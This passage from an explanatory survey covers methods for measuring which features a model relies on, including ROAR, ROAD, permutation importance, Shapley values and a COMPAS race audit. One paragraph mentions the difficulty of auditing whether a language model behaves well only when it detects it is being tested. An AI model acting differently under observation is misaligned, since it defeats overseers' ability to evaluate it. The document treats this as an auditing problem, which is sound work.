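A retrained network can also learn from the deletion itself. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted that the positions of the missing pixels give it additional cues. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) analysed the problem with a simple example. Suppose a network must classify an object as on the left or right of an image. A good attribution method marks the object, so ROAR deletes it and leaves a blank area. The retrained network can then classify the image correctly from the position of the blank area. The good attribution method gets a poor score because accuracy stays high.

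Let C be the correct class, M the mask that records which pixels are missing, and x′ the altered image. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one variable reveals about another. Rong and colleagues show that

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side is the information the altered image contains about the class, which largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. On the right, the first term is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what ROAR should measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the third is what the mask would add to the information already in the altered image. If the replacement colour makes missing pixels obvious, the altered image already reveals the mask, so the third term is zero and all the mask's information about the class counts towards the result.

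Rong and colleagues' solution, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills in the missing pixels with noisy estimates based on their neighbours, which makes the mask harder to detect. This made the rankings of attribution methods more consistent, for example between deleting the most important pixels first and deleting the least important first. Retraining then made little difference to the results, so ROAD omits it, which cuts computation by up to 99%. Without retraining, however, ROAD is an intervention on the original network.

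Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, identify a different problem with both tests. They blurred the importance scores from attribution methods before deciding which pixels to delete. Blurring can't add information about the network, because it uses only the scores. But one form of blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78. A second form improved them in 74 and 76, respectively.

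This seems to happen because blurring makes the deleted areas more compact. On bird photographs, retrained networks had an accuracy of 71% when half the pixels were missing at random, but only 28% when the missing half formed a single random rectangle. Neither pattern depended on any network's decisions.

Song and colleagues also give a minimal example with two coin tosses, X1 and X2, where the outcome to predict is X1. One ranking reflects which coin each model relies on, so it puts X1 first for some models and X2 first for others. Another ranking always puts X1 first, so it contains no information about any model. ROAR scores the second ranking higher because deleting X1 always makes the outcome unpredictable.

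Song and colleagues advise against ranking attribution methods by ROAR or ROAD scores alone, though they don't recommend abandoning either. They suggest also reporting how smooth the importance scores are. More recent work combines several measures. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), for example, reports ROAD results together with measures of whether the highlighted pixels fall on the object. Those additional measures don't depend on deletion, but they can't establish what a network uses either, because it may also use the background.

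### How much a good model could use a feature

Retraining produces one alternative model. Fisher and colleagues instead consider a whole Rashomon set: every model of a chosen type whose error is close to a reference model's. They first define a single model's reliance on a feature as a ratio:

MR(f) = (expected loss with the feature shuffled) / (expected loss without shuffling).

A ratio of 1 means shuffling the feature doesn't change the loss, and a ratio of 2 means shuffling doubles it. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest ratio in the Rashomon set. If even the highest ratio is close to 1, no good model of that type depends much on the feature for its accuracy, and if the lowest is well above 1, every good model of that type does. This gives an exact meaning to the claim that a model "could use" a feature, regardless of which learning method produced the model.

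In the two-model example, consider all linear models w₁X1 + w₂X2 whose error is within 0.05 of the best. Such a model's error exceeds the best by

(1 − w₁)² + w₂² − 1.8(1 − w₁)w₂.

For a given w₂, this is smallest when 1 − w₁ = 0.9w₂, when it equals 0.19w₂². A model can therefore be in the set only if 0.19w₂² is at most 0.05, which means w₂ is between about −0.51 and 0.51. Model A's weight on X2 is 0 and model B's is 0.5, so the set includes both a model that doesn't use X2 and one that uses it about as much as any model in the set can.

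The formula treats 1 − w₁ and w₂ in the same way, so w₁ must lie between about 0.49 and 1.51, and every model in the set uses X1. Refitting already implied this, because the best model without X1 has an error 0.19 above the minimum, well outside the tolerance of 0.05. In general, refitting shows whether some good model can do without a feature, while model class reliance also shows how much another good model might depend on it.

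Fisher and colleagues' ratio leads to a similar conclusion. If the noise has variance 1, shuffling X2 raises model B's error from 1.05 to 1.50, a ratio of 1.43. That is the highest ratio in the set, and the lowest is about 0.98. An auditor who knew only this range and that the audited model was in the set couldn't tell whether it was A or B.

### Race and sex in the COMPAS score

Model class reliance is more informative when an auditor can see a model's outputs but not the model itself. Fisher and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. COMPAS doesn't take race as an input, but critics worry that it relies on race through proxies.

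The researchers used public records of 3,373 Black and White defendants from Broward County, Florida. They trained flexible regression models to predict each defendant's COMPAS score for violent reoffending, not whether the person reoffended. The models used age, race, sex, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony. The Rashomon set contained models whose error exceeded a reference model's error by no more than about 10% of the reference model's cross-validated error.

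| Measure | Race and sex | Age, priors and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Loss ratio after retraining without them | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| Model class reliance | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |

The retrained model did slightly better without race and sex, but this does not establish that they play no part in the score. In the wider analysis, some models that predicted the score well did not rely on race and sex, but for others, shuffling these features might increase the error by up to 56%, or up to 73% after allowing for sampling error. Fisher and colleagues concluded that race and sex have somewhere between no role and a modest one, and matter less than the other three features.

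This conclusion about COMPAS assumes that the Rashomon set contains a model that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on proxies missing from the data. Nobody can check this assumption without access to the tool. The researchers also counted prior offences as an acceptable feature, although they note that unequal arrest rates can make prior convictions a proxy for race. A low figure for race and sex therefore doesn't rule out a racial effect that operates through a defendant's record.

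The range can also be hard to calculate. Fisher and colleagues give practical methods for linear models and for the type of regression they used on COMPAS, but they describe the calculation for neural networks as an open problem.

### Retraining large language models

Retraining is practical for models that learn from tables, and researchers with enough computing power can do it for moderately sized image networks. Hooker and colleagues trained 2,700 networks, five on each of 540 altered datasets. Retraining a leading language model from scratch even once would cost far more than most audits could justify, and one retraining wouldn't show how much the result varies between runs.

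Removing the feature would also be difficult. Text has no column for race, and names, dialects and places can all indicate it. An auditor who deleted every document containing such clues would remove much else, so if the new model were less accurate, the loss of that other material might be the reason. If the auditor deleted only explicit mentions of race, the new model could still learn about it from the remaining clues.

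Two alternatives take less compute than retraining a full-size model from scratch, but each tests something different. Training a small model from scratch shows what small models can do without the information, which may not apply to larger ones. Repeating only the last stage of training leaves in place whatever the model learned earlier, such as the information about tense in Ravichander and colleagues' pretrained word embeddings.

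Even a full retraining would not settle whether an existing model acts on test awareness. Suppose a developer trained a new model on text that contained no discussion of AI testing, and the new model behaved equally well in tests and in ordinary use. This would show that a model can behave well without being trained on such discussion, but the existing model might still behave well only when it detects a test.

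## Should a feature's importance be judged on its own or given the other features?

An auditor studying one particular model has to keep it fixed and change the feature's values. The replacement values can come from all the cases in the data, or only from cases that are similar in every other respect. This choice can reduce a large importance score to almost zero, and statisticians still disagree about which is right.

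### Two meanings of "marginal"

A marginal association is a link between one feature and the outcome when the other features are ignored. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) gives an example from earlier research on surgery. Hospitals with more complications also had more deaths, but the link disappeared once researchers took account of how ill the patients were. The complication rate therefore predicts deaths by itself but adds little to a prediction that already accounts for illness.

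In a marginal permutation, the auditor keeps the model fixed and shuffles a feature's column across all cases. Each case then gets a value from the feature's overall ("marginal") distribution, regardless of its other features. The resulting change in the model's loss or output is the feature's marginal permutation importance.

The two approaches can disagree completely. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which X1 and the outcome Y are independent standard normal variables, X2 is an exact copy of X1, and the model outputs X1 − X2. The output is always zero, so the mean squared error is 1. Shuffling X1 breaks the match between the copies and raises the error to 3. X1 therefore has a marginal permutation importance of 2, although it has no association with the outcome. This would mislead a scientist who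 wanted to know what predicts Y, but an auditor could correctly conclude from it that the model reads X1.

The two-model example shows the reverse. X2 on its own is correlated with Y, but shuffling X2 has no effect on model A because model A doesn't use it.

### Shuffling across all cases or within similar ones

Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests. Each tree in a forest learns from a random sample of the training cases, and the cases left out of that sample (the "out-of-bag" cases) can serve as test data. For each tree, the auditor shuffles feature j among the out-of-bag cases and calculates

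VIⱼ = (share classified correctly before shuffling) − (share classified correctly after shuffling).

The feature's importance is the average over all trees. For any other model f with loss L, the equivalent measure is the average of

L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)).

Strobl and colleagues pointed out that this score can be positive for two reasons. Let Z be all the other features. Shuffling Xⱼ across all cases leaves the distribution of the data unchanged only if

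P(Y, Xⱼ, Z) = P(Y, Z) · P(Xⱼ),

which requires Xⱼ to be independent of both the outcome and the other features. A feature can therefore get a high score just because it is correlated with other features. The paper considered only the link with the outcome to be of interest, so it proposed shuffling Xⱼ among cases with the same values of Z. That leaves the distribution unchanged whenever

P(Y, Xⱼ | Z) = P(Y | Z) · P(Xⱼ | Z),

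meaning that Xⱼ adds no information about the outcome for someone who knows Z.

Few cases match exactly on every other feature, so the method uses approximate groups:

1. Record a tree's accuracy on its out-of-bag cases.
2. Find every value at which the tree splits the features in Z, and use these values to divide the cases into cells.
3. Shuffle Xⱼ within each cell.
4. Record the accuracy again, and average the loss of accuracy over all trees.

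In their simulation, Strobl and colleagues included a feature in Z only if its correlation with Xⱼ was at least 0.2. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) treats this type of threshold as a setting that makes the measure more marginal or more conditional.

*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) describes another method, which works for any type of model. An auditor predicts Xⱼ from the other features, then adds to each prediction the residual (the part the prediction missed) from another case. This gives correct results when the residuals are independent of the other features, as they are for normally distributed data.

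Strobl and colleagues compared marginal and conditional shuffling on simulated data with 12 features. The first four had correlations of 0.9 with each other and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The next four were uncorrelated and had coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0. Marginal shuffling gave the correlated features scores that were much too high for their coefficients. With conditional shuffling, the two features with coefficients of 5 scored about the same as the two with coefficients of −5. The scores of the other two correlated features also fell but were still somewhat too high.

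The paper treated a high score for a feature with a coefficient of zero as an error, because its aim was to identify the features that influence the outcome. But it found that the trees often split on such a feature when it was correlated with an influential one. To that extent the forest used the feature, and someone auditing the forest would want to know. A later letter, *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, accepts that the marginal result is "not outright wrong", because there are different concepts of importance when features are correlated.

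The choice also affected results on real data about whether short protein fragments bind to a target. Among 104 chemical properties, polarity at the third position rose from 11th to 7th in importance under conditional shuffling, overtaking two properties correlated with influential ones.

### Redrawing X2 in models A and B

Suppose model A outputs X1 and model B outputs (X1 + X2)/2, where the two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. An auditor replaces X2 with a new value, X2′, and calculates the mean squared change in each model's output.

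Model A's output never changes, while Model B's output changes by (X2′ − X2)/2. If X2′ comes from the overall distribution, it is independent of X2, so their difference has variance 2. Halving the difference divides its variance by four, so the change in Model B's output has variance 0.5.

For the conditional version, the auditor uses the fact that

X2 = 0.9 × X1 + r,

where r is independent of X1 and has variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The auditor keeps X1 and draws a new r. The difference between the new and old values of X2 then has variance 2 × 0.19 = 0.38, and dividing by four gives 0.095.

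| Model | X2 redrawn from all cases | X2 redrawn given X1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.095 |

Both versions correctly show that only model B uses X2, but this depends on measuring the change in output. Breiman's and Strobl's measures use the change in accuracy or loss, which can be very different. The marginal shuffle raises model B's mean squared error by 0.45, but the conditional redraw doesn't raise it. Y depends on X2 only through X1, so the new X2 has the same relationship to X1 and Y as the old one. Individual predictions change, but they are no worse on average.

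If an auditor measured conditional importance by loss, X2 would score zero even for a model that output 0.9 × X2 and read nothing else. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove more generally that if a feature adds no information about the outcome beyond the other features, and the method for redrawing it is accurate, its score tends to zero even when the model is wrong. They regard this as an advantage, which it is for a scientist choosing which variables to study. An auditor who wants to know what a model uses should instead measure the change in the model's output.

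### The link with refitting

Conditional permutation is closely related to retraining without the feature. Under squared loss, the best possible predictor is μ(X) = E[Y | X], the average outcome for cases with features X. Let X̃ be the same case with feature j redrawn given the other features. Then

E[(Y − μ(X̃))²] = E[(Y − μ(X))²] + E[(μ(X) − μ(X̃))²].

There is no cross term because the best predictor's error, Y − μ(X), averages zero for every X, whatever the redrawn value. The rise in loss is therefore equal to the mean squared change in output. For given values of the other features, μ(X) and μ(X̃) are independent draws from the same distribution. The mean squared difference between two such draws is twice the variance, so

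rise in loss from the conditional redraw = 2 × E[Var(μ(X) | X₋ⱼ)],

where X₋ⱼ is all the features except j.

Now suppose the auditor leaves feature j out. The best predictor without it is the average of μ(X) over the plausible values of feature j. The added error is the mean squared distance from that average, which Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, give as

cost of leaving feature j out = E[Var(μ(X) | X₋ⱼ)].

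The rise in loss from conditional permutation is therefore exactly twice the rise from leaving the feature out and refitting the model. The refitted model replaces the missing feature with an average, but the fixed model uses a random value as if it were the true one. Hooker and Mentch prove a version of this result for linear models fitted by least squares.

Model A is the best predictor in the two-model example, so it can be used to check the relationship between redrawing and refitting. Redrawing X1 given X2 raises its error by 0.38, twice the 0.19 increase from refitting without X1. This factor of two does not have to hold for other models, and the same redraw raises model B's error by only 0.19.

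Reyero Lobo and colleagues use the connection to estimate how much predictions worsen when a feature is left out, without retraining the model. Their adjusted method needs a model that predicts the feature from the other features, which is often simpler than a second model of the outcome. The connection also means that, for a very good model, conditional permutation importance measured by loss gives the same information as retraining.

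### Near-duplicate features

The main argument for conditional measures is that marginal shuffling creates rare or impossible cases. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that takes sex and pregnancy status as inputs. Shuffling pregnancy status would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women, and its output for those men may not be useful to the auditor. A good conditional method would never create these cases.

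But conditional measures give low scores to features that are nearly copies of each other, even when the model uses both. Suppose a model outputs (X1 + X2)/2, as model B does, and the features have correlation ρ. The formulas in Zhu and Apley give a mean squared change of 0.5 when the auditor redraws either feature from all cases, and 0.5 × (1 − ρ²) when the auditor redraws it given the other.

| Correlation | Marginal score for each feature | Conditional score for each feature |
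|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.010 |
| 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.001 |

At a correlation of 0.999, the redrawn value is almost the same as the original, so the test hardly changes the input. Both features therefore have a conditional score close to zero, and an auditor could conclude that neither affects the model much, even though the model's output is their average.

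Conditional and marginal scores can also rank features differently. Zhu and Apley consider a linear model with a third feature, X3, that is independent of X1 and X2. If X1 and X2 have weights of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and X3 has a weight of 0.5, then X3 has the highest conditional score (0.5, compared with 0.38 for each of the others) but the lowest marginal score (0.5, compared with 2). Zhu and Apley think that understating the importance of X1 and X2, as the conditional scores do, is just as serious as testing a model on unrealistic cases. They add that it would be especially misleading if people could later control X1 and X2 separately, because the correlation might then disappear.

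The compensation effect in retraining has the same cause. In a linear model where feature j has coefficient βⱼ, Verdinelli and Wasserman show that the cost of leaving the feature out is

βⱼ² × E[(Xⱼ − E[Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ])²].

The first factor is how strongly the outcome depends on the feature, and the second is how much the feature still varies when the others are fixed. If the second factor is small, the result will be small even if the first is large. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this effect correlation distortion, having earlier called it "correlation bias" in *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021). In simulations with a correlation of 0.8, *Disentangled Feature Importance* also found that leave-one-out measures substantially understated the importance of correlated features.

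Verdinelli and Wasserman proposed that a measure of importance should be zero only if the best predictor does not depend on the feature, should not depend on how the features are correlated, and should equal βⱼ² in a linear model. One measure that meets these conditions is how much prediction error would increase without the feature if it were independent of the others. But estimating this requires predictions for combinations of values that are scarce or absent in the data, so they call removing the effect of correlation a "Faustian bargain". They recommend dividing the ordinary increase in error from leaving the feature out by the second factor above. This gives βⱼ² for a linear model but doesn't fully remove the distortion from correlation for other models.

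Not everyone accepts these conditions. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that whether importance should be free of correlation depends on what someone wants it to measure. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) derives how the two approaches respond to correlation without arguing for either.

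Much of this dispute concerns a feature's importance in the population, which researchers have to infer from data. Verdinelli and Wasserman say that if two features are always identical, the data cannot show how important each one is. An auditor with access to a fixed model can give it inputs in which the two features differ and see which one changes the output. This test shows how the model computes its output, but the result matters in practice only if the features sometimes differ in use, or if the auditor needs to know which column the model uses.

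One compromise, used by Zhu and Apley, is to measure importance with accumulated local effects, which use small changes instead of a full shuffle. In the simplest version, the auditor divides the feature's range into short intervals. For each real case in an interval, the auditor moves the feature from one end of the interval to the other, keeps the other features fixed, and records the change in output. The auditor averages these changes within each interval, adds the averages across the range to get a curve, and takes the curve's variance as the importance. For X2, this gives 0 in model A and 0.5² = 0.25 in model B, whatever the correlation. The method tests the model close to real cases, but when two features are almost identical, even a small change to one may produce an unrealistic case.

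Verdinelli and Wasserman also suggest measuring correlated features as a group. If an auditor shuffles X1 and X2 together, keeping each pair intact, the mean squared change in output is 2 for model A and 1.9 for model B. This avoids unrealistic combinations of X1 and X2 and shows that both models use the information in the pair, but it doesn't show that only model B reads X2.

### Shapley values

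The same dispute arises for Shapley values, a popular way to explain individual outputs. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's payoff among its members. Applied to a model, it divides the difference between the output for one case and the average output among the features. Let v(S) be the expected output when only the features in a set S are known. Feature i's Shapley value is its average contribution,

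v(S with i added) − v(S),

over every order in which the features could become known.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, describe two ways to define v:

- Observational, or conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The unknown features take values that are plausible given the known ones.
- Interventional: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. The unknown features take values from their overall distribution, whatever the known ones are.

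The difference is easy to calculate for model A, which outputs X1. With no features known, the expected output is 0. If X2 becomes known first, the observational expectation changes to 0.9 × x2, because X2 predicts X1. If X1 is already known, learning X2 changes nothing. The observational Shapley value of X2 is the average of these two contributions:

½ × 0.9 × x2 + ½ × 0 = 0.45 × x2.

Model A doesn't use X2, but the observational method assigns X2 a contribution of 0.45 times its value. With the interventional method, setting X2 doesn't change the distribution of X1, so both of X2's contributions are zero.

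For model B, the interventional value of X2 is 0.5 × x2 and the observational value is 0.725 × x2 − 0.225 × x1. When both features equal 1, the results are:

| Model | Observational value of X2 | Interventional value of X2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The observational method gives nearly the same answer for a model that ignores X2 and one that uses it.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a similar example to argue for the interventional method. Two binary features are always equal and the model uses only the first, but the second still has a nonzero observational value. The paper was a response to SHAP, a widely used software package whose original justification used observational expectations but which approximated them with interventional ones in practice. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation.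 Janzing and colleagues considered this a mistake because they thought the interventional expectations were the right quantity to begin with.

Their argument is causal. They distinguish a person's true characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. The characteristics may affect one another, but the model's output depends only on the numbers. An auditor can therefore calculate the effect of changing an input without knowing what causes what in the outside world.

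The main objection to the interventional method, as to marginal shuffling, is that it can evaluate a model on impossible combinations of values. Chen and colleagues cite work that raises this objection, and they conclude that the choice depends on whether someone wants to explain the model or the data. They support this with two experiments.

In the first experiment, they trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then changed as many as ten of them, in order, to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much more when they followed the interventional ranking than the observational one. This makes sense because the observational ranking can include features the model doesn't use, and changing those doesn't affect the predicted risk.

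In the second, they used real data on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to use a few features from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also credited genes that were correlated with those in the model but had been left out. A biologist looking for genes to test would prefer this ranking, even though it describes the model less accurately.

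Verdinelli and Wasserman dispute some researchers' suggestion that Shapley values solve the problem of duplicate features. They consider a version based on prediction error, in which the outcome depends on one of d identical features with variance 1 and coefficient β. Each copy has a value of β²/d, so with 20 copies, each may look unimportant.

### Auditing a feature that has proxies

For an auditor, the choice of method matters most when the feature has proxies. Suppose a lender's model takes an applicant's sex and title, such as Mr or Ms, and the title always reveals the sex. Redrawing sex given the title never changes the applicant's sex, so its conditional importance is zero however much the model relies on it. A marginal shuffle would reveal that reliance, but it would also create applicants whose title and sex conflict. Shuffling the two columns together would avoid those conflicts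 and show whether the model uses the information in either column.

When a model's input includes only a proxy for the protected attribute, as in the Target example, neither way of shuffling the attribute changes the output, and the attribute's interventional Shapley value is zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that observational Shapley values could help detect such proxies. In one test, they trained a model to use age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not an input, but its observational value was nonzero because it was correlated with the inputs.

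That kind of result is a reason to investigate further, but it isn't evidence that the model uses an input as a proxy for the missing feature. X2 also has a nonzero observational value in Model A, although only X1 affects the outcome. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can also identify possible proxies.

An auditor can learn more by choosing which features to hold fixed. Relative feature importance, a measure in *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on feature-importance software, redraws a feature given any set of the other features. An empty set gives the marginal version, and the full set gives the conditional one. Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor who wants to know whether a particular group of medical measurements could replace another measurement. Only an intermediate set can answer that question.

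The same approach can help with proxies. Suppose a model scores applicants using only their postcodes. The scores have a variance of 1, of which 0.2 comes from differences between the averages of racial groups and 0.8 from differences within them. Shuffling postcodes among all applicants produces a mean squared change in output of 2 × 1 = 2. Shuffling them only within racial groups produces a change of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The remaining 0.4 comes from differences between the groups, so a fifth of the variance in the model's output is associated with race. The auditor needs data on the applicants' race to do this calculation, even though race is not an input to the model.

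When auditors report a conditional score, they should say which features they held fixed. If they held the applicant's title fixed, a score near zero for sex supports only the claim that the model does not use sex beyond what the title reveals, which is much weaker than the claim that the model does not use sex.

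## What goes wrong when permuted inputs fall outside the training data?

A marginal shuffle can create impossible cases, such as the pregnant men in Hooker and Mentch's example. If a hospital model learned from 500 men and 500 women, and 50 of the women were pregnant, shuffling pregnancy status would put about 25 of those pregnancies on men's records. The model would still produce a risk score for each of these men, but nothing in its training determined what that score should be. Statisticians call producing outputs for inputs unlike the training data "extrapolation".

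Shuffling can also produce retired children and people who left high school before they were born (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026, *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*). The model was never trained on such combinations and will probably never receive them in use (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020, *Interpretable Machine Learning*). An importance score that averages over them may therefore depend on behaviour that users will never see.

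### A simulation with a known answer

Hooker and Mentch measured the problem with simulated data, in work they later published with Zhou as *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (2021). The outcome was

Y = X1 + X2 + X3 + X4 + X5 + 0·X6 + 0.5·X7 + 0.8·X8 + 1.2·X9 + 1.5·X10 + ε,

where each feature was uniform between 0 and 1 and the noise ε had a standard deviation of 0.1. All ten features have the same spread, so their coefficients give the right order of importance, and X1 to X5 should tie. In one condition the features were independent. In the other, X1 and X2 had a correlation of 0.9. The 2019 version of the paper averages each feature's rank over 10 simulated datasets of 200 cases, for random forests, neural networks and linear models.

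When X1 and X2 were correlated, forests and networks ranked them too high, but linear models kept the right order. Hooker and Mentch proved why. For a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected rise in squared error from shuffling feature j is

2 × βⱼ² × Var(Xⱼ),

which doesn't involve the correlation. A uniform feature has a variance of 1/12, so a feature with a coefficient of 1 scores about 0.167 whatever it is correlated with.

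In *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation* (2024), Liang, Jemielita and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 datasets for each level of correlation. Forests again ranked the pair too high, more so as the correlation rose. In a variant where X1 had a coefficient of zero, they also ranked it too high once its correlation with X2 reached 0.5.

The result for networks is less certain. Borgonovo and colleagues used datasets of 2,000 cases and 50 repetitions, and only the forest gave the pair inflated scores. Their network explained 99% of the variance in new data, compared with 85% for the forest. The network had probably learned something close to the true linear rule, which would still give sensible predictions somewhat outside the training data.

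### How forests and networks extrapolate

Hooker and Mentch explain the forests' errors with a simpler case, in which Y = X1 + ε and X2 is strongly correlated with X1 but has no effect on Y. A regression tree divides the plane of possible inputs into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each one. Every point belongs to some rectangle, even in corners where there are no data. A training case can affect the prediction for a point only if the two could share a rectangle, and such cases are called the point's potential nearest neighbours.

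Suppose a case has X1 = 0.9 and X2 = 0.9, and shuffling changes X2 to 0.1. The right prediction is still 0.9. But the training cases lie along the diagonal, where X1 and X2 are similar, so a rectangle that contains the new point must stretch far to reach any of them. If the tree has mostly split on X1, the rectangle is tall and narrow and reaches cases near (0.9, 0.9), so the tree predicts about 0.9. If the tree has mostly split on X2, the rectangle is wide and flat and reaches cases near (0.1, 0.1), so the tree predicts about 0.1.

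At the original point, both types of tree predict about 0.9, so the forest's reliance on X2 causes almost no error. If the forest has equal numbers of both types, shuffling X2 changes its prediction to 0.5. This creates an error of 0.4, so the irrelevant feature gets a high importance score.

This only partly explains why X1 and X2 both score too high when both affect the outcome. Hooker and Mentch add that two correlated features with similar effects produce a stronger combined signal. Cases with a high X1 usually also have a high X2, so a split on either feature separates high outcomes from low ones especially well, and trees split on these features more often.

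Networks fail differently. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks with 20 hidden units each and found that their predictions varied much more away from the data than near it. They compare this to fitting a high-degree polynomial, which can swing widely outside the range of the data. If a network's output at an impossible input equals the right answer plus an unrelated error with mean 0 and variance v, the expected squared loss rises by v, so the errors raise the importance score even though they average out to zero.

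Linear models can also predict badly on permuted inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted one to the Boston Housing data, which record house prices and 13 other features for 506 areas, and included the products of pairs of features. The model explained about 92% of the variance in test data. Shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large residential plots, raised its mean squared error by about 220. Predicting the average price everywhere would have given an error of only about 84, the variance of the prices. Multiplying a shuffled feature by an unshuffled one can produce values far larger than any in the data, and the model multiplies these by its weights, which can lead to large prediction errors.

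The random forest was much less affected on these data. Its predictions are averages of outcomes in the training set, so they can be wrong in regions without training data but always stay within the range of prices in that set. The linear model had no such limit. For one area with a price of 8.8 (in thousands of dollars) and a prediction of 6.0, SHAP assigned the property-tax rate a contribution of 448. Some of the predictions used to calculate that figure were around −1,000. SHAP has the same weakness as a marginal shuffle because it draws the unknown features from their overall distribution.

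### A false account of the world, or of the model?

Critics of marginal shuffling sometimes conflate two complaints, one of which is that the score misdescribes the world. A biologist who saw a high score for a gene with no effect on a disease might waste years studying that gene. This complaint has little force for someone auditing the model, because a forest that splits on an irrelevant feature does use that feature. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) likewise recommends the marginal distribution for explaining a model.

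The other complaint is that the score misdescribes the model, which should worry an auditor. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers a model with three inputs, where X3 is always the product of X1 and X2. Replacing X3 alone almost always breaks this relationship. The model has learned little about the resulting input combinations, so its outputs on them may have no bearing on how it handled any real case.

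Defenders of marginal methods can reply that odd behaviour on impossible inputs is still a fact about the function. Janzing and colleagues take the function's inputs to be numbers that someone can set independently of the person they describe. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give a definition that fits this view. A feature satisfies their "global functional null" if the model's output never depends on it anywhere in the input space. The corresponding measure is

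sup |f(x) − f(x′)|,

the largest difference in output between any two inputs that differ only in that feature. How often those inputs occur makes no difference. By this standard, a hospital model that responds to pregnancy only in men does use pregnancy status.

The reply is correct, but it widens the range of cases to include many that the model will never see.

Adding a third model, C, to the two-model example shows how much the answers can vary. As before, model A outputs X1 and model B outputs the average of X1 and X2. Model C outputs X2 when the two features differ by more than 2, and X1 otherwise.

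In real data, X1 − X2 has a variance of 0.2, so a difference of 2 is about 4.5 standard deviations. It occurs in about eight cases per million. After a marginal shuffle of X2, the difference has a variance of 2, and about 16% of cases cross the threshold. The mean squared changes in output are:

| Model | X2 redrawn from all cases | X2 redrawn given X1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.095 |
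| C | 1.14 | less than 0.0001 |

Model C gives the same output as model A in all but about eight real cases per million. In almost every real case, it also satisfies what Raskutti and colleagues call the local functional null, meaning that small changes to X2 don't change its output. Model B uses X2 in every case, yet the marginal score makes C look more than twice as reliant on X2 as B.

An auditor should still care how model C behaves on those inputs if it could receive them in deployment. Clerks mistype values, databases attach one person's record to another, and a model may be sold to a hospital or lender whose population has weaker correlations between inputs. Applicants may also change one input on purpose to get a better result. If such problems made X1 and X2 differ by more than 2 in 1% of cases, X2 alone would determine model C's output in those cases. A guarantee that a model can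 never respond to a protected attribute has to cover every input the software accepts.

A marginal score of zero is easier to interpret than a positive one. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof by Verdinelli and Wasserman that the marginal measure based on changes in output is zero only if the model doesn't depend on the feature. If the score is positive, an auditor can find the altered cases that contribute most to it and check whether similar cases could occur. For model C, those cases would all be pairs of values more than 2 apart.

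### Detecting extrapolation in forests

Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, offer a statistical test that warns when extrapolation may have distorted a forest's permutation scores. For an input x, they find the training cases in the same final rectangle, or "leaf", of each tree i. They call this group the leaf community, Lᵢ(x), and calculate the average distance from x to all these cases:

D(x) = Σᵢ Σ d(x, z) / Σᵢ |Lᵢ(x)|,

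where the inner sum is over the cases z in Lᵢ(x). A large distance means the forest is basing its prediction on cases unlike x.

Shuffling any feature can increase this distance somewhat, so the test needs a comparison:

1. Before training, add a baseline feature of random numbers between 0 and 1, independent of everything else.
2. Shuffle the feature of interest and calculate D for each case.
3. Shuffle the baseline feature instead and calculate D for the same cases.
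4. Take the average difference between the two distances.
5. Randomly swap the two labels within each pair many times, recalculating the average difference each time. The p-value is the share of these differences that are more extreme than the original.

The researchers tested this on an outcome that was the sum of eight features plus noise, with 500 cases. Two features had a correlation of 0.75 and the rest were independent. Over 10 simulated datasets and 25 shuffles of each, the p-values for the correlated pair mostly fell between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median for each independent feature was well above 0.5. The test also worked when the two features were the sine and cosine of the same random angle. Each almost determines the other, but their correlation is zero, so checking correlations would have missed the problem.

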